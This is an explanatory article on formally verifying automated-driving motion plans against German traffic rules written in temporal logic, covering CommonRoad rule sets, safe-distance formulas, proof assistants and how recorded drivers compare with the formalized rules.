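# Formal Verification of Motion Plans Against Machine-Readable Traffic Rules

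## What does it mean to verify a motion plan against traffic rules?

Formal verification is a family of methods for proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, rather than testing the system for errors. Computer scientists developed it for programs and digital circuits, and researchers in control and robotics later applied it to machines that move through the physical world. In automated driving, the proof is often about a single motion plan, or trajectory, which is the sequence of positions, headings and speeds that the car is to follow over the next few seconds. A program checks the plan before the car carries it out. It can check whether the plan obeys traffic rules that researchers have rewritten as logical formulas, and whether the plan could end in a collision. Researchers call the car whose plan they are checking the ego vehicle.

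### From sensor data to a plan

Most driving software consists of modules that work in sequence. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a description of nearby objects and their speeds, the lanes, and what the signs and lights show. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner then computes a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys work along this division and finds that legal rules are relevant to every stage. For example, if a perception network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the planner will apply the wrong rule.

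A planner computes a detailed trajectory for only the next few seconds of the journey. The car follows it for a fraction of a second before the planner replaces it with a new one based on fresher sensor data. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. The cycle repeats several times a second, so any check of the plan must also finish in a fraction of a second.

In an engineered planner, programmers specify how the car chooses its trajectory. The program may switch between fixed states, such as lane keeping, turning and yielding, or search many candidate trajectories for the one with the lowest cost. An engineer can find a rule such as "if the light is red, decelerate to a stop" in the code and change it. A learned planner is a neural network trained to drive, usually on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving. Sometimes it is part of an end-to-end system, a network trained as a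 whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Whatever the network has learned of the traffic code is spread over its numerical weights, and nobody can read it from them. Engineered planners may also fail to account for the full traffic code. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, write that existing planners either overlook traffic rules, learn them implicitly through deep learning, or cover only a limited selection.

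### Obeying a rule and avoiding a collision

Whether a plan obeys the traffic rules is a separate question from whether it can lead to a collision. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, quoted in translation in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever et al., 2022), requires a car with an automated driving function both to comply with traffic regulations on its own and to have an accident prevention system.

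A car approaches a stop sign at a crossroads with a clear view in all directions. Its plan is to slow to walking pace, roll over the line and drive on. The plan cannot lead to a collision, because nobody else is near enough to reach the crossing in time, but it still breaks the law. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff turned the German stop-sign rule into a formula. With the waiting time they set in their tests, the formula requires a car to stand in front of the line for three seconds.

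A plan can also obey the rule and fail the collision check. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and another car at the same speed cuts in 5 metres ahead. In Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues' *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, the safe distance at this speed comes to about 11 metres. Because the ego vehicle did not cause the short gap, the formula gives it three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance. A plan that holds the speed for one second and then brakes gently meets this deadline, so it complies with the rule.

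The same work assumes that the car in front can brake at up to 10.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle at up to 10 m/s². If the car in front brakes as hard as it can straight after the cut-in, its rear bumper stops about 48 metres beyond where the ego vehicle's front bumper was when the braking began. The ego vehicle needs 54 metres to stop, even if it abandons its plan and brakes fully after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A verifier that allows for hard braking therefore has to reject this plan, although a rule checker accepts it.

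The term "safety specification" is also confusing, because in formal methods it means any requirement that some undesired thing never happens, even if that thing isn't dangerous. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives the example "stay in lane for all times", which is a safety specification although changing lanes is acceptable.

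Traffic rules also enter the collision check as assumptions about other road users. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines legal safety to mean that the automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Under this definition, a verifier must account for a neighbouring car that brakes hard, but not for one that drives against the traffic.

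### Testing, monitoring and formal verification

Developers test a self-driving car by driving or simulating it in a sample of situations and inferring how it will do in those they have not tried. The sample has to be enormous. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an estimate that it would take 440 million kilometres of driving to show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car performs better than humans. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to start again after every major software change. The distance required depends a good deal on what it is supposed to prove. Zhao and colleagues, referring to a report by the RAND Corporation, give a figure of tens of billions of miles to show an acceptable level of safety across all scenarios.

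Simulation is faster and cheaper than road testing, but its results depend on how closely the simulated world resembles the real one. They also depend on which rules are tested. In 2021, Zhang, Hong and colleagues found in *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* that existing road and simulation tests checked only fundamentals such as collision avoidance and following distance. The tests left out the rules for crosswalks and intersections, where the right behaviour depends on the scene.

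Monitoring, also called runtime verification, evaluates a formula step by step on a single trajectory. The verdict is exact but applies only to that trajectory. The trajectory may be a recording of past traffic, as when Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their interstate rules on data from more than 2,500 vehicles. It may also be a plan that the car has not yet carried out, combined with a prediction of what other road users will do. In that case, the verdict is only as good as the prediction. If the car ahead is predicted to keep its speed but brakes instead, a plan that looked compliant may turn out to violate the rule.

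Formal verification in the strict sense covers every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. For the car ahead, the verifier computes the whole area the car could cover at each moment, given limits on how hard it can brake, accelerate and swerve, rather than a single predicted path. It accepts the plan only if the ego vehicle stays out of that area. The underlying technique computes reachable sets, the sets of all states that a vehicle can get into. The proof applies to a real street only as far as the model's simplifications of the car and road hold there.

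Zhao and colleagues scored road tests, sampled simulation and formal methods from 0 to 10 on a range of criteria. Formal methods did best on the cost of verification and of repeating it after a software change, and worst on the realism of the model. The scores are the reviewers' judgement, not experimental results, but the pattern is plausible. The reviewers also think development often requires combining approaches.

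### One plan at a time

Verifying every traffic situation before a car goes on sale is infeasible. Pek and colleagues illustrate this with a scene of ten other road users and five lanes, which they describe using 63 variables, with four for each road user, three for each lane and eight for the ego vehicle. If every variable can take 20 values, there are 20<sup>63</sup>, or about 10<sup>82</sup>, distinct situations, which they say is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

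They verify the plan online, meaning while the car is driving. In every planning cycle, the program takes the current measurements and checks the plan for the current situation with a new proof. It never has to deal with the rest of the 10<sup>82</sup> situations, because the car meets only one at a time.

In a method that originated at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the checking program forms a safety layer between the planner and the controller. It needs only the planned trajectories and the detected objects as input. It takes the first part of the main planner's proposed trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, an evasive or braking manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. If the combination passes the check, the car may drive the first part while the program looks for a new fail-safe trajectory that branches off further along. If it finds none, the car carries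 out the old one, which has already passed. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) gives the forecast span as three to six seconds.

This arrangement appeals to manufacturers because they only have to certify the layer. It checks whatever trajectory arrives, so engineers can rewrite the planner or replace it with a machine-learned one without certifying the new planner. The prototype modules were a few thousand lines of code, short enough for tools that prove code correct. Manufacturers still have to justify the layer, the perception system that supplies its input and the designers' assumptions.

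### CommonRoad and its maps

Much of the research on this subject relies on CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning benchmarks that TUM publishes along with software. Each benchmark combines a driving scenario, a planning problem (a starting state and a goal), a vehicle model with its parameters, and a cost function that rates solutions. Its unique ID lets another group run exactly the same experiment. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, researchers designed others to create a particular dangerous situation, and a program generates the rest. A leaderboard ranks the solutions that users submit. TUM's *CommonRoad* page also lists tools for reading and displaying scenarios, converting maps from other formats, filling maps with simulated traffic, and checking whether a car can drive a given trajectory.

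The maps consist of lanelets, which are short, drivable pieces of road. Each lanelet has a left and a right boundary made of connected straight segments, and these boundaries also determine the direction of travel. Every lanelet has links to the lanelets before, after and beside it, and a program assembles whole lanes by following the links forwards and backwards. A lanelet can also refer to the stop line, traffic signs and traffic light that apply to it.

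With such a map, a program can check statements that a human would judge by eye. A vehicle is on a lanelet if the area it covers overlaps the lanelet's area. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common. A yes-or-no statement like these, with an exact definition, is called a predicate, and the formalized rules are built from predicates.

### Always, at some point, before, ever since

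A predicate describes a single moment, but most traffic rules concern a stretch of time. Researchers express these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if–then".

| Operator | Meaning | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| globally (G) | true at every moment from now on | The car never exceeds the speed limit. |
| eventually (F) | true at some moment from now on | A car on the access ramp ahead will enter the motorway, so the ego vehicle must not move over into the right-hand lane. |
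| once (O) | true at some earlier moment | A car that crosses the line at a stop sign must have stopped there before. |
| since (S) | one statement has been true ever since another was | A car must wait at a yellow light if it has been able to stop comfortably ever since the light changed. |

The operators can sit inside one another. In slightly shortened form, the stop-sign formula of Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reads:

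G ( passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ⟹ O ( G<sub>[0, 3 s]</sub> ( stop line in front ∧ standing still ) ) )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part requires the car to stand still for three uninterrupted seconds with the line in front of it. "Once" means that this happened at some earlier moment. It must have happened whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign, and the outermost "globally" extends this requirement to the entire drive. The rolling car from the empty crossroads fails because it never stood still before the line for three full seconds.

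The yellow-light rule needs "since" because the duty to stop depends on the past. A driver who is ten metres from the line when the light changes cannot stop in time and may go on. In the same work, a car has to wait only if it has been able to stop before the intersection, without braking harder than 4 m/s², ever since the light last showed something other than yellow.

Three temporal logics recur in this literature. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses only the order of events, and metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and it builds its predicates from real-valued signals such as speed and distance. Mehdipour and colleagues give everyday examples. LTL is enough for "slow down until the pedestrian has reached the sidewalk", but "come to a complete stop within five seconds" and the three-second wait at the stop sign need MTL. In STL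 the speed limit becomes the inequality v(t) < v<sub>max</sub>, and the difference between the two speeds is the margin by which the car complies. A measure called robustness is based on this margin.

### What a guarantee promises

Every guarantee in this field is conditional. Pek, Koschi and Althoff's collision theorem is typical. It guarantees that a plan is free of collisions with other road users if, at every moment of the planning period, the area the ego vehicle may cover does not overlap the areas those road users may cover. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already made the condition explicit in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, where the guarantee holds "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

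Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume in their experiments that other vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 8 m/s², and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s². They also assume that vehicles do not drive backwards in their lane or change into a lane with the opposite direction of travel. If the program observes a road user breaking one of these assumptions, it drops the assumption for that road user and computes a larger area that the road user could reach. This protects later plans, but the proof for the plan the car was already carrying out no longer applies, because it relied on the broken assumption.

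Proofs of rule compliance are also conditional. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff assume an unobstructed view over the intersection and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police hand signals. A plan that satisfies their formulas obeys the German rules as they formalized them, at intersections of that kind, provided that the car has detected the other vehicles correctly and the map shows the right signs. The proof does not cover a cyclist riding out from behind a parked lorry, though the car may still respond correctly.

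## How is a traffic code translated into temporal logic?

Section 4(1) of Germany's traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO), covers the distance to the vehicle ahead. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) quotes an English version in which a driver must, "as a rule, keep a sufficient distance" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down or stops. A program can measure the distance, but it cannot check whether the distance is sufficient until someone defines "sufficient" in numbers.

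Maierhofer and colleagues explain the vagueness by the needs of the courts, which have to judge cases even when evidence is missing. An automated car records the traffic around it, so it can work with a much more exact rule. In their 2020 work on motorways, which they call interstates, they describe four steps from the legal text to a formula:

1. Extract the rule from all the legal sources that bear on it, including statutes, court decisions, commentaries and advice from lawyers.
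2. Combine these sources into a precise sentence in ordinary language, which also states when the rule applies.
3. Define the predicates and functions that the sentence needs, in a form that other rules can reuse.
4. Combine the predicates into a temporal logic formula that matches the sentence.

The sentence from step 2 lets lawyers check the interpretation without reading any logic. The formula may still mistranslate that sentence, but an engineer can check for this.

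### The safe-distance rule, step by step

§ 4(1) StVO regulates following distance and also restricts when a driver may brake, so the researchers split it into two rules, R-G1 for the distance and R-G2 for unnecessary braking. R-G1 also draws on article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which Germany and many other countries base their traffic law.

The ordinary-language version of R-G1 requires a car to keep enough distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them stop suddenly. It also gives the car time to restore that distance after another vehicle cuts in. The sentence Esterle and colleagues quote from § 4(1) doesn't mention cut-ins, and only its words "as a rule" leave room for this exception.

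The predicates measure positions along the centre line of a lane. A vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle if its rear bumper is further along that line than the ego vehicle's front bumper. A cut-in is under way if the other vehicle covers more than one lane, the ego vehicle's lane is one of them, and the other vehicle is heading towards the ego vehicle's side of the road. With these predicates, the formula reads:

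G ( in the same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬ O<sub>[0, 3 s]</sub> ( cut-in ∧ P ¬ cut-in ) ⟹ safe distance kept )

The operator P, "previously", refers to the time step before. The inner bracket is true only at the first moment of a cut-in, when the cut-in is under way but was not one step earlier. The "once" operator makes the formula true if such a moment occurred in the last three seconds, in which case the rule does not yet apply to that vehicle. Without P, the exemption would last until three seconds after the cut-in ended. If a driver took four seconds to cross the lane marking, the ego vehicle would then be allowed to keep too short a gap for seven seconds.

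Esterle and colleagues give a general method for handling such exceptions. They split a rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the car must then do), and extend the premise with the negation of every exception. The negated "once" in R-G1 has this form.

It remains to define the safe distance. The ego vehicle must come to a stop behind the point where the leading vehicle stops if both brake as hard as they can:

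d<sub>safe</sub> = v<sub>ego</sub>² / (2 a<sub>ego</sub>) − v<sub>lead</sub>² / (2 a<sub>lead</sub>) + v<sub>ego</sub> · t<sub>r</sub>

Here v is speed, a is maximum braking deceleration, and t<sub>r</sub> is the ego vehicle's reaction time, during which its speed stays constant. With the values from the earlier cut-in example (10 m/s² for the ego vehicle, 10.5 m/s² for the leader and 0.3 seconds) and both cars driving at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 45 metres to stop and the leader needs 42.9. The difference is 2.1 metres, and the reaction time adds 9, for a total of 11.1 metres.

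According to Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, German legal commentary gives no fixed figure for the safe following distance. The following driver must be able to stop behind the vehicle in front if it makes an unexpected emergency stop, which depends on the road surface, the two speeds and the driver's response time. The paper's example assumes that every driver reacts within one second and can brake at 8 m/s². German drivers also know the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading.

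| Assumptions, with both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Distance |
|---|---|
| Parameters of Maierhofer and colleagues | 11.1 m |
| The same, but the ego vehicle can brake at only 8 m/s² | 22.4 m |
| Example values of Rizaldi and colleagues | 30 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 m |

Reaction time accounts for most of the gap between 11 and 30 metres, because each extra tenth of a second adds 3 metres. A driver following at 11.1 metres who took a second to react would hit the car ahead if it made an emergency stop. The formula is just as sensitive to braking, and the required distance doubles if the ego vehicle can brake 2 m/s² less hard than the researchers assumed. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not clearly define how to estimate maximum braking, which can also change with the road surface. A formula with exact numbers can therefore give the wrong answer on a wet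 road unless someone updates them.

### Nine rules for the motorway

R-G1 is one of nine rules that Maierhofer and colleagues published for motorways. The G rules are general, and the I rules apply to interstates. Six of the nine are based partly on a legal commentary on German road traffic law.

| Rule | What the ego vehicle must do | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| R-G1 | Keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead in its lane | § 4(1) StVO; Vienna Convention 13(5) |
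| R-G2 | Not brake abruptly without reason | § 4(1) StVO; Vienna Convention 17(1) |
| R-G3 | Keep to the speed limits for the lane and vehicle type, be able to stop within its field of view, and be able to slow down comfortably for the next limit | § 3 and § 18 StVO; sign 274 |
| R-G4 | Not impede the traffic by driving too slowly, unless a slow vehicle is ahead | § 1(2) and § 3(2) StVO |
| R-I1 | Not stop, except in congestion or behind a standing vehicle | § 12(1) and § 18(8) StVO |
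| R-I2 | Not drive faster than traffic to its left, with exceptions for queues, broad lane markings and access ramps | § 7(2), § 7(2a) and § 7a StVO |
| R-I3 | Not make a U-turn or reverse | § 18(7) StVO |
| R-I4 | Help to form an emergency lane in congestion or slow-moving traffic | § 11(2) StVO |
| R-I5 | Not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter it from a ramp | § 1(2) StVO |

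Much of the translation involves replacing vague words with thresholds. "Congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at no more than 10 km/h. The limit is 30 km/h for "slow-moving traffic" and 60 km/h for a "queue of vehicles". A car may pass a queue on the right at only a "slightly higher speed", defined as less than 20 km/h faster. The researchers list all these values as user-defined parameters, so another group could choose different ones and get a different result for the same drive. For instance, if a queue is moving at 55 km/h, a car that passes it on the right at 80 km/h violates R-I2, but it would comply if the permitted difference were 30 km/h.

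Some thresholds are generous. A car impedes traffic under R-G4 only if it drives at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed it could otherwise drive. Where there is no speed limit, the researchers assume a suggested speed of about 132 km/h, so a passenger car with an empty road ahead can travel at 80 km/h without breaking the rule.

Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff (2025), in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, describe R-G1 and R-I5 as the most complex formulas in the set. The others only require some condition to hold at every time step. R-I5 is harder because it depends on whether the vehicle on the ramp will enter the motorway later. A program can look this up in a recording, but must predict it when checking a plan.

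### Stopping at the line

In 2022, Maierhofer and colleagues applied the same four steps to intersections, with support from lawyers at the University of Würzburg, and produced five rules, R-IN1 to R-IN5. R-IN1 is the stop-sign rule with the three-second wait. The legal description of the sign that they quote requires the driver to stop and give way but includes no duration. The researchers again chose this parameter themselves.

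The full formula applies only if no working traffic light controls the intersection. "Passing" the stop line means that the line is in front of the car now but not at the next time step. In the formula's conclusion, the car counts as standing still if its speed is at most 0.1 m/s, and the line counts as in front of the car only if it is less than one metre away. A car that waits two metres short of the line and then rolls across without stopping again therefore violates the rule.

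The "once" operator in R-IN1 has no time limit, so a full stop at one stop sign would also satisfy the formula at the next one. The researchers avoid this by assuming the scene contains only one intersection. They argue that this is no real restriction, since a car on the road can update the scene frequently.

R-IN2 covers traffic lights. A lane can have one light for going straight on and another for turning right, so the formula has a separate part for each direction. It exempts cars turning right at a light with a green arrow sign (sign 720) beside it, which allows them to turn right on red after stopping.

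### Who has priority?

The other three rules depend on which of two vehicles has the right of way. The researchers gave every sign a number for each direction in which a car can leave the intersection, and the higher number has priority. These are the main entries:

| Sign | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road that bends left (306 with plate 1002-10) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Priority road that bends right (306 with plate 1002-20) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
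| Priority road (306), or priority at the next intersection (301) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No sign, or traffic from the right has priority (102) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way (205) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop (206) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (720) | – | – | 0 |

The plates are small supplementary signs below the main one. If several signs apply to a vehicle, the program uses the most specific, so a plate overrides the priority sign above it. A driver who follows a priority road round a left-hand bend has a priority value of 5, and one who leaves it by going straight on has 4. Both have priority over a driver at a give-way sign, who has 2.

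If the two numbers are equal and no traffic light is working, R-IN3 gives priority to the vehicle from the right. R-IN3 also covers two cars that approach from different side roads with give-way signs. R-IN4 applies when the other vehicle has the higher number. R-IN5 requires an ego vehicle turning left to let oncoming traffic pass unless signs give the ego vehicle priority. It also protects an oncoming vehicle turning right into the same road.

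All three rules have the same conclusion. The ego vehicle must either stay out of the intersection or not endanger the other vehicle from then on. To define "endanger", the researchers use a conflict area, which is the part of the intersection that lies on the other vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle does not endanger the other vehicle if it meets these conditions:

- While the ego vehicle is in the conflict area, the other vehicle does not arrive there within the next second.
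- While the other vehicle is in the conflict area, the ego vehicle does not enter it within the next half second.
- The ego vehicle does not make the other vehicle brake. It counts as doing so if the other vehicle is at most 15 metres behind it along the lane and is slowing down by 1 m/s² or more.

Suppose the ego vehicle crosses a priority road and clears the other car's lane after two seconds. If the other car arrives after 2.8 seconds, the ego vehicle has violated the rule, even though nobody had to brake. If the other car arrives after 3.2 seconds, the crossing is lawful, provided the other car did not have to slow down within those 15 metres.

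The braking condition is a crude test of whether the ego vehicle caused another driver to brake. It counts against the ego vehicle when the other driver slows down for an unrelated reason, and it misses a driver who brakes sharply from 20 metres away, though the time gaps may still catch some of these cases. The researchers derive the condition from § 1(2) and § 8(2) StVO, a commentary and a decision by the higher regional court in Schleswig, but list the distances and times as their own parameters.

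### Why durations need a clock

Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic (MTL) for these rules because linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot model a duration. If the stop-sign rule specified only the order of events, a car that stopped for a tenth of a second before crossing the line would satisfy it. The "does not endanger" condition and the cut-in exception also depend on time intervals.

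This limit can be avoided if the data has a fixed time step. At ten steps per second, three seconds are thirty steps. LTL's "next" operator moves forward one step, so a formula can require the car to be standing now and at every step up to the thirtieth. Lercher and colleagues rely on this, noting that the interstate and intersection rules have an equivalent LTL form when the step size is fixed. They write the intervals as numbers of steps to keep the formulas short. If the data has 25 steps per second instead, the same wait takes 75 steps and the LTL formula must be rewritten, while the MTL formula stays the same.

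### Overtaking in a proof assistant

Before the CommonRoad rules existed in MTL, Rizaldi and colleagues (2017) formalized part of the German overtaking rule in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof its user develops, and HOL (higher-order logic) is the language of these proofs. The team included computer scientists in Munich and lawyers in Würzburg.

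They divide the task into codification and concretisation. Codification means writing the legal sentence as a formula in which terms such as "overtaking" are still undefined. Concretisation means defining these terms by positions, speeds and accelerations. They codified three requirements of § 5(4) StVO in LTL:

- A driver who moves to the left lane to overtake must not endanger those behind. In the formula, the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind it when it begins to overtake.
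- The driver must move back to the right as soon as possible. In the formula, the car starts to return exactly when there is enough room to do so.
- The driver must not obstruct the vehicle that he or she has overtaken. In the formula, the car keeps a safe distance from that vehicle as it finishes the manoeuvre.

Court decisions influenced the first formula. They allow a driver to pull out even if someone behind has to slow down, as long as that person can do so safely, so the formula defines "endanger" in terms of safe distance.

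The program detects overtaking by finding four moments in the recorded positions: when the car touches the lane marking, when it is completely in the left lane, when it touches the marking again, and when it is completely back in its original lane. An Isabelle proof shows that the program finds these moments correctly.

The proof about safe distance shows what a proof assistant can add. Comparing the points where the two cars come to rest, as the formula for R-G1 does, can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, reacts within one second and can brake at 8 m/s². The vehicle ahead drives at 15 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 45 metres to stop and the other vehicle 37.5, so comparing stopping points gives a safe gap of 7.5 metres. But the ego vehicle comes 12.9 metres closer while both are still moving. If it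 starts 10 metres behind, it hits the other vehicle, although its stopping point would have been 2.5 metres short of the other vehicle's.

Rizaldi and colleagues distinguished five cases by where the ego vehicle stops, and found two further distinctions while working on the formal proof. They proved in Isabelle that the resulting test is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a distance exactly when there is no collision. The simpler formula in R-G1 is safe under Maierhofer and colleagues' assumption that the vehicle in front can brake harder than the ego vehicle, which rules out the collision in the example.

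Isabelle can also generate a program from the definitions in the proof. This avoids the mistakes a programmer might make when turning a correct formula into code, so the user only has to trust Isabelle and its code generator. In this case, the proofs are about real numbers, but the program used a computer's ordinary rounded numbers for the team's numerical example, so the proofs did not fully cover its results. Isabelle users can close such gaps with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding. The team's definition of a lane also could not represent a road with a 90-degree turn, though they described a way around this.

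The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated manoeuvre of about eight seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h overtook another at 40 km/h. The car satisfied every formula except the one requiring it to return to its lane as soon as possible. LTL allows no delay between having enough room and starting to return, so a car that starts a moment later violates the rule. The researchers mention signal temporal logic as a way to allow some time. The car did satisfy a weaker formula they tried, which only prohibits returning before there is enough room.

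No proof of this kind can show that the formula matches the law. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* calls the question of how to ensure that digital rules agree with the original intent of the traffic rules "significant and unresolved". For example, Rizaldi and colleagues define overtaking in their Isabelle proofs as changing lanes, passing and returning to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that passing a vehicle already counts as overtaking. A driver who passes a car and stays in the left lane has therefore overtaken it under the court's definition but not under the one in the proofs.

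Esterle and colleagues, who wrote their own set of German rules in LTL, also found a conflict in the StVO itself. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn (the zip rule). The StVO does not describe the zip rule as an exception to the right of way, so the two contradict each other. A court can settle this case by case, and the researchers note that courts often divide the blame after an accident, but a program needs the order of precedence specified in advance.

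### The rule sets available today

The nine motorway rules and five intersection rules remain the core of what CommonRoad offers. Lercher and colleagues evaluated rules from both sets with the original parameter values. The 2020 and 2022 publications refer readers to longer lists online.

Software for applying the rules has appeared more slowly. In 2021, CommonRoad announced a competition that would assess motion plans partly on their compliance with traffic rules. A user later asked in the project's forum whether there would be tools for road rules, as there already were for rules at sea. The team replied that it expected to release a tool for evaluating traffic rules in mid-2024. In January 2026, CommonRoad's website still listed no traffic-rule monitor among its tools.

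In October 2025, the project published a toolbox that simplifies its rules to suit the current traffic situation (CommonRoad, 2025). The toolbox removes parts of a formula that cannot affect the result in that situation. If no vehicle is approaching from the right, for example, the car will satisfy R-IN3 whatever it does, so the planner can ignore that rule.

Pedestrians and cyclists are the largest omission from the formalized rules. A 2022 TUM thesis proposal gave the example that the StVO distinguishes between overtaking a vehicle and overtaking a cyclist. It proposed adapting the existing rules and writing new ones in MTL.

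## Do the formalized rules match how people drive and what courts decide?

Researchers can test a formalized rule by checking it against recorded traffic and counting how many drivers comply. Maierhofer and colleagues did this for eight of their nine motorway rules, mostly with highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones above German motorways. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

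| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| R-G1: safe distance | 62.92% |
| R-G2: no unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| R-G3: speed limits | 77.92% |
| R-G4: not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| R-I1: no stopping | 100% |
| R-I2: not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| R-I3: no U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| R-I4: emergency lane | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores are little evidence of how people drive, because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or reversed, and no situation called for an emergency lane. The scores show that these formulas raise no false alarms in flowing traffic, but not that they would catch a driver who blocked an emergency lane. The recordings also contained no access ramps, so the researchers tested R-I5 on a separate CommonRoad scenario, in which one vehicle broke the rule and two obeyed it.

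The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.27 per cent, and 63.44 per cent broke at least one, so fewer than 2 per cent broke more than one. Perhaps drivers who follow too closely are mostly stuck behind someone and cannot speed. Every formula begins with "globally", so a vehicle that breaks a rule even for a moment fails it. A longer recording of each vehicle would probably contain more violations, and the share of drivers who obey all eight rules on a whole journey may be well below 36.56 per cent.

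### Did the drivers break the law?

A driver who violates a formalized rule may have broken the law, or the rule may be stricter than the law. For the safe-distance rule, which of these is true depends on the situation. When one car follows another at a steady 108 km/h, the formula requires a gap of only about 11 metres, which a car covers in less than 0.4 seconds. A driver closer than this is also far below the German rule of thumb of 54 metres, so a court is unlikely to be more lenient than the formula.

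Overtaking is less clear. When a car at 108 km/h comes up behind a lorry at 80 km/h, the required distance grows to about 30 metres, because the lorry is slower and needs less road to stop. The two count as in the same lane as long as any part of the car overlaps the lorry's lane, so a driver who starts to pull out with 25 metres left fails, even if the car is out of the lane a second later. The grace period for cut-ins does not apply, because it covers only vehicles that move in front of the ego vehicle. § 4(1) StVO requires the distance "as a rule", so a court could excuse this. The 37 per cent who failed may include both kinds of driver.

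The speed rule, R-G3, is as strict as the law but stricter than enforcement in practice. It has no tolerance, so a lorry at 81 km/h breaks the 80 km/h limit for its vehicle type. Manas and colleagues describe work by McLachlan and others that allows 5 per cent above the limit to reflect this, which would let the lorry drive at 84 km/h. R-G3 also combines four limits into a single result, so the figure of 77.92 per cent doesn't show which of them drivers exceeded.

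### Stop signs and traffic lights

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the intersection rules on recordings from inD, a drone dataset of German intersections, using two intersections with priority signs. Almost all vehicles obeyed the priority rule and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90 per cent satisfied the stop-sign formula.

The last figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop-sign rule. The formula restricts only cars that cross the line at a stop sign, and most vehicles in the recordings never did, so they counted as compliant. If one vehicle in five had crossed the line, for example, 90 per cent compliance would mean that half of those drivers had failed to stop properly.

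The researchers explain that drivers rolled through at low speed and that some stopped on the line or shortly after it. Rolling through breaks both the law and the formula, since the sign requires drivers to stop. If a driver stops for one second, sees that the road is clear and drives on, the driver breaks only the formula, because the researchers chose the three-second wait themselves.

The researchers tested the traffic-light rule in SUMO, a traffic simulator, using five scenarios with random traffic and light cycles. About 18 per cent of the vehicles violated the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. These results show that the monitor can detect violations and that a program written to imitate traffic does not automatically satisfy a formalized rule, but they are not evidence about how people drive. The researchers also built scenarios by hand to cover all five rules, including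 one in which a car runs a red light and one in which a car ignores another's priority.

How often drivers break a rule is a poor guide to how dangerous the violations are. According to official statistics that the researchers quote for 2019, mistakes over priority caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents in Germany, following too closely 16.1 per cent and inappropriate speed 10.8 per cent. Yet almost every driver at the two intersections respected priority, while more than a third of the motorway drivers broke the distance rule. The samples are too small and too different to compare directly.

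### A number in place of a judge

A judge deciding whether a driver braked unnecessarily can ask how hard the driver braked, what he or she saw, and whether that was a good enough reason. The formula for R-G2 replaces these questions with a threshold of 2 m/s²:

- If no vehicle is ahead in the lane, the ego vehicle may not brake harder than 2 m/s².
- If a vehicle is ahead at a safe distance, the ego vehicle may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle.
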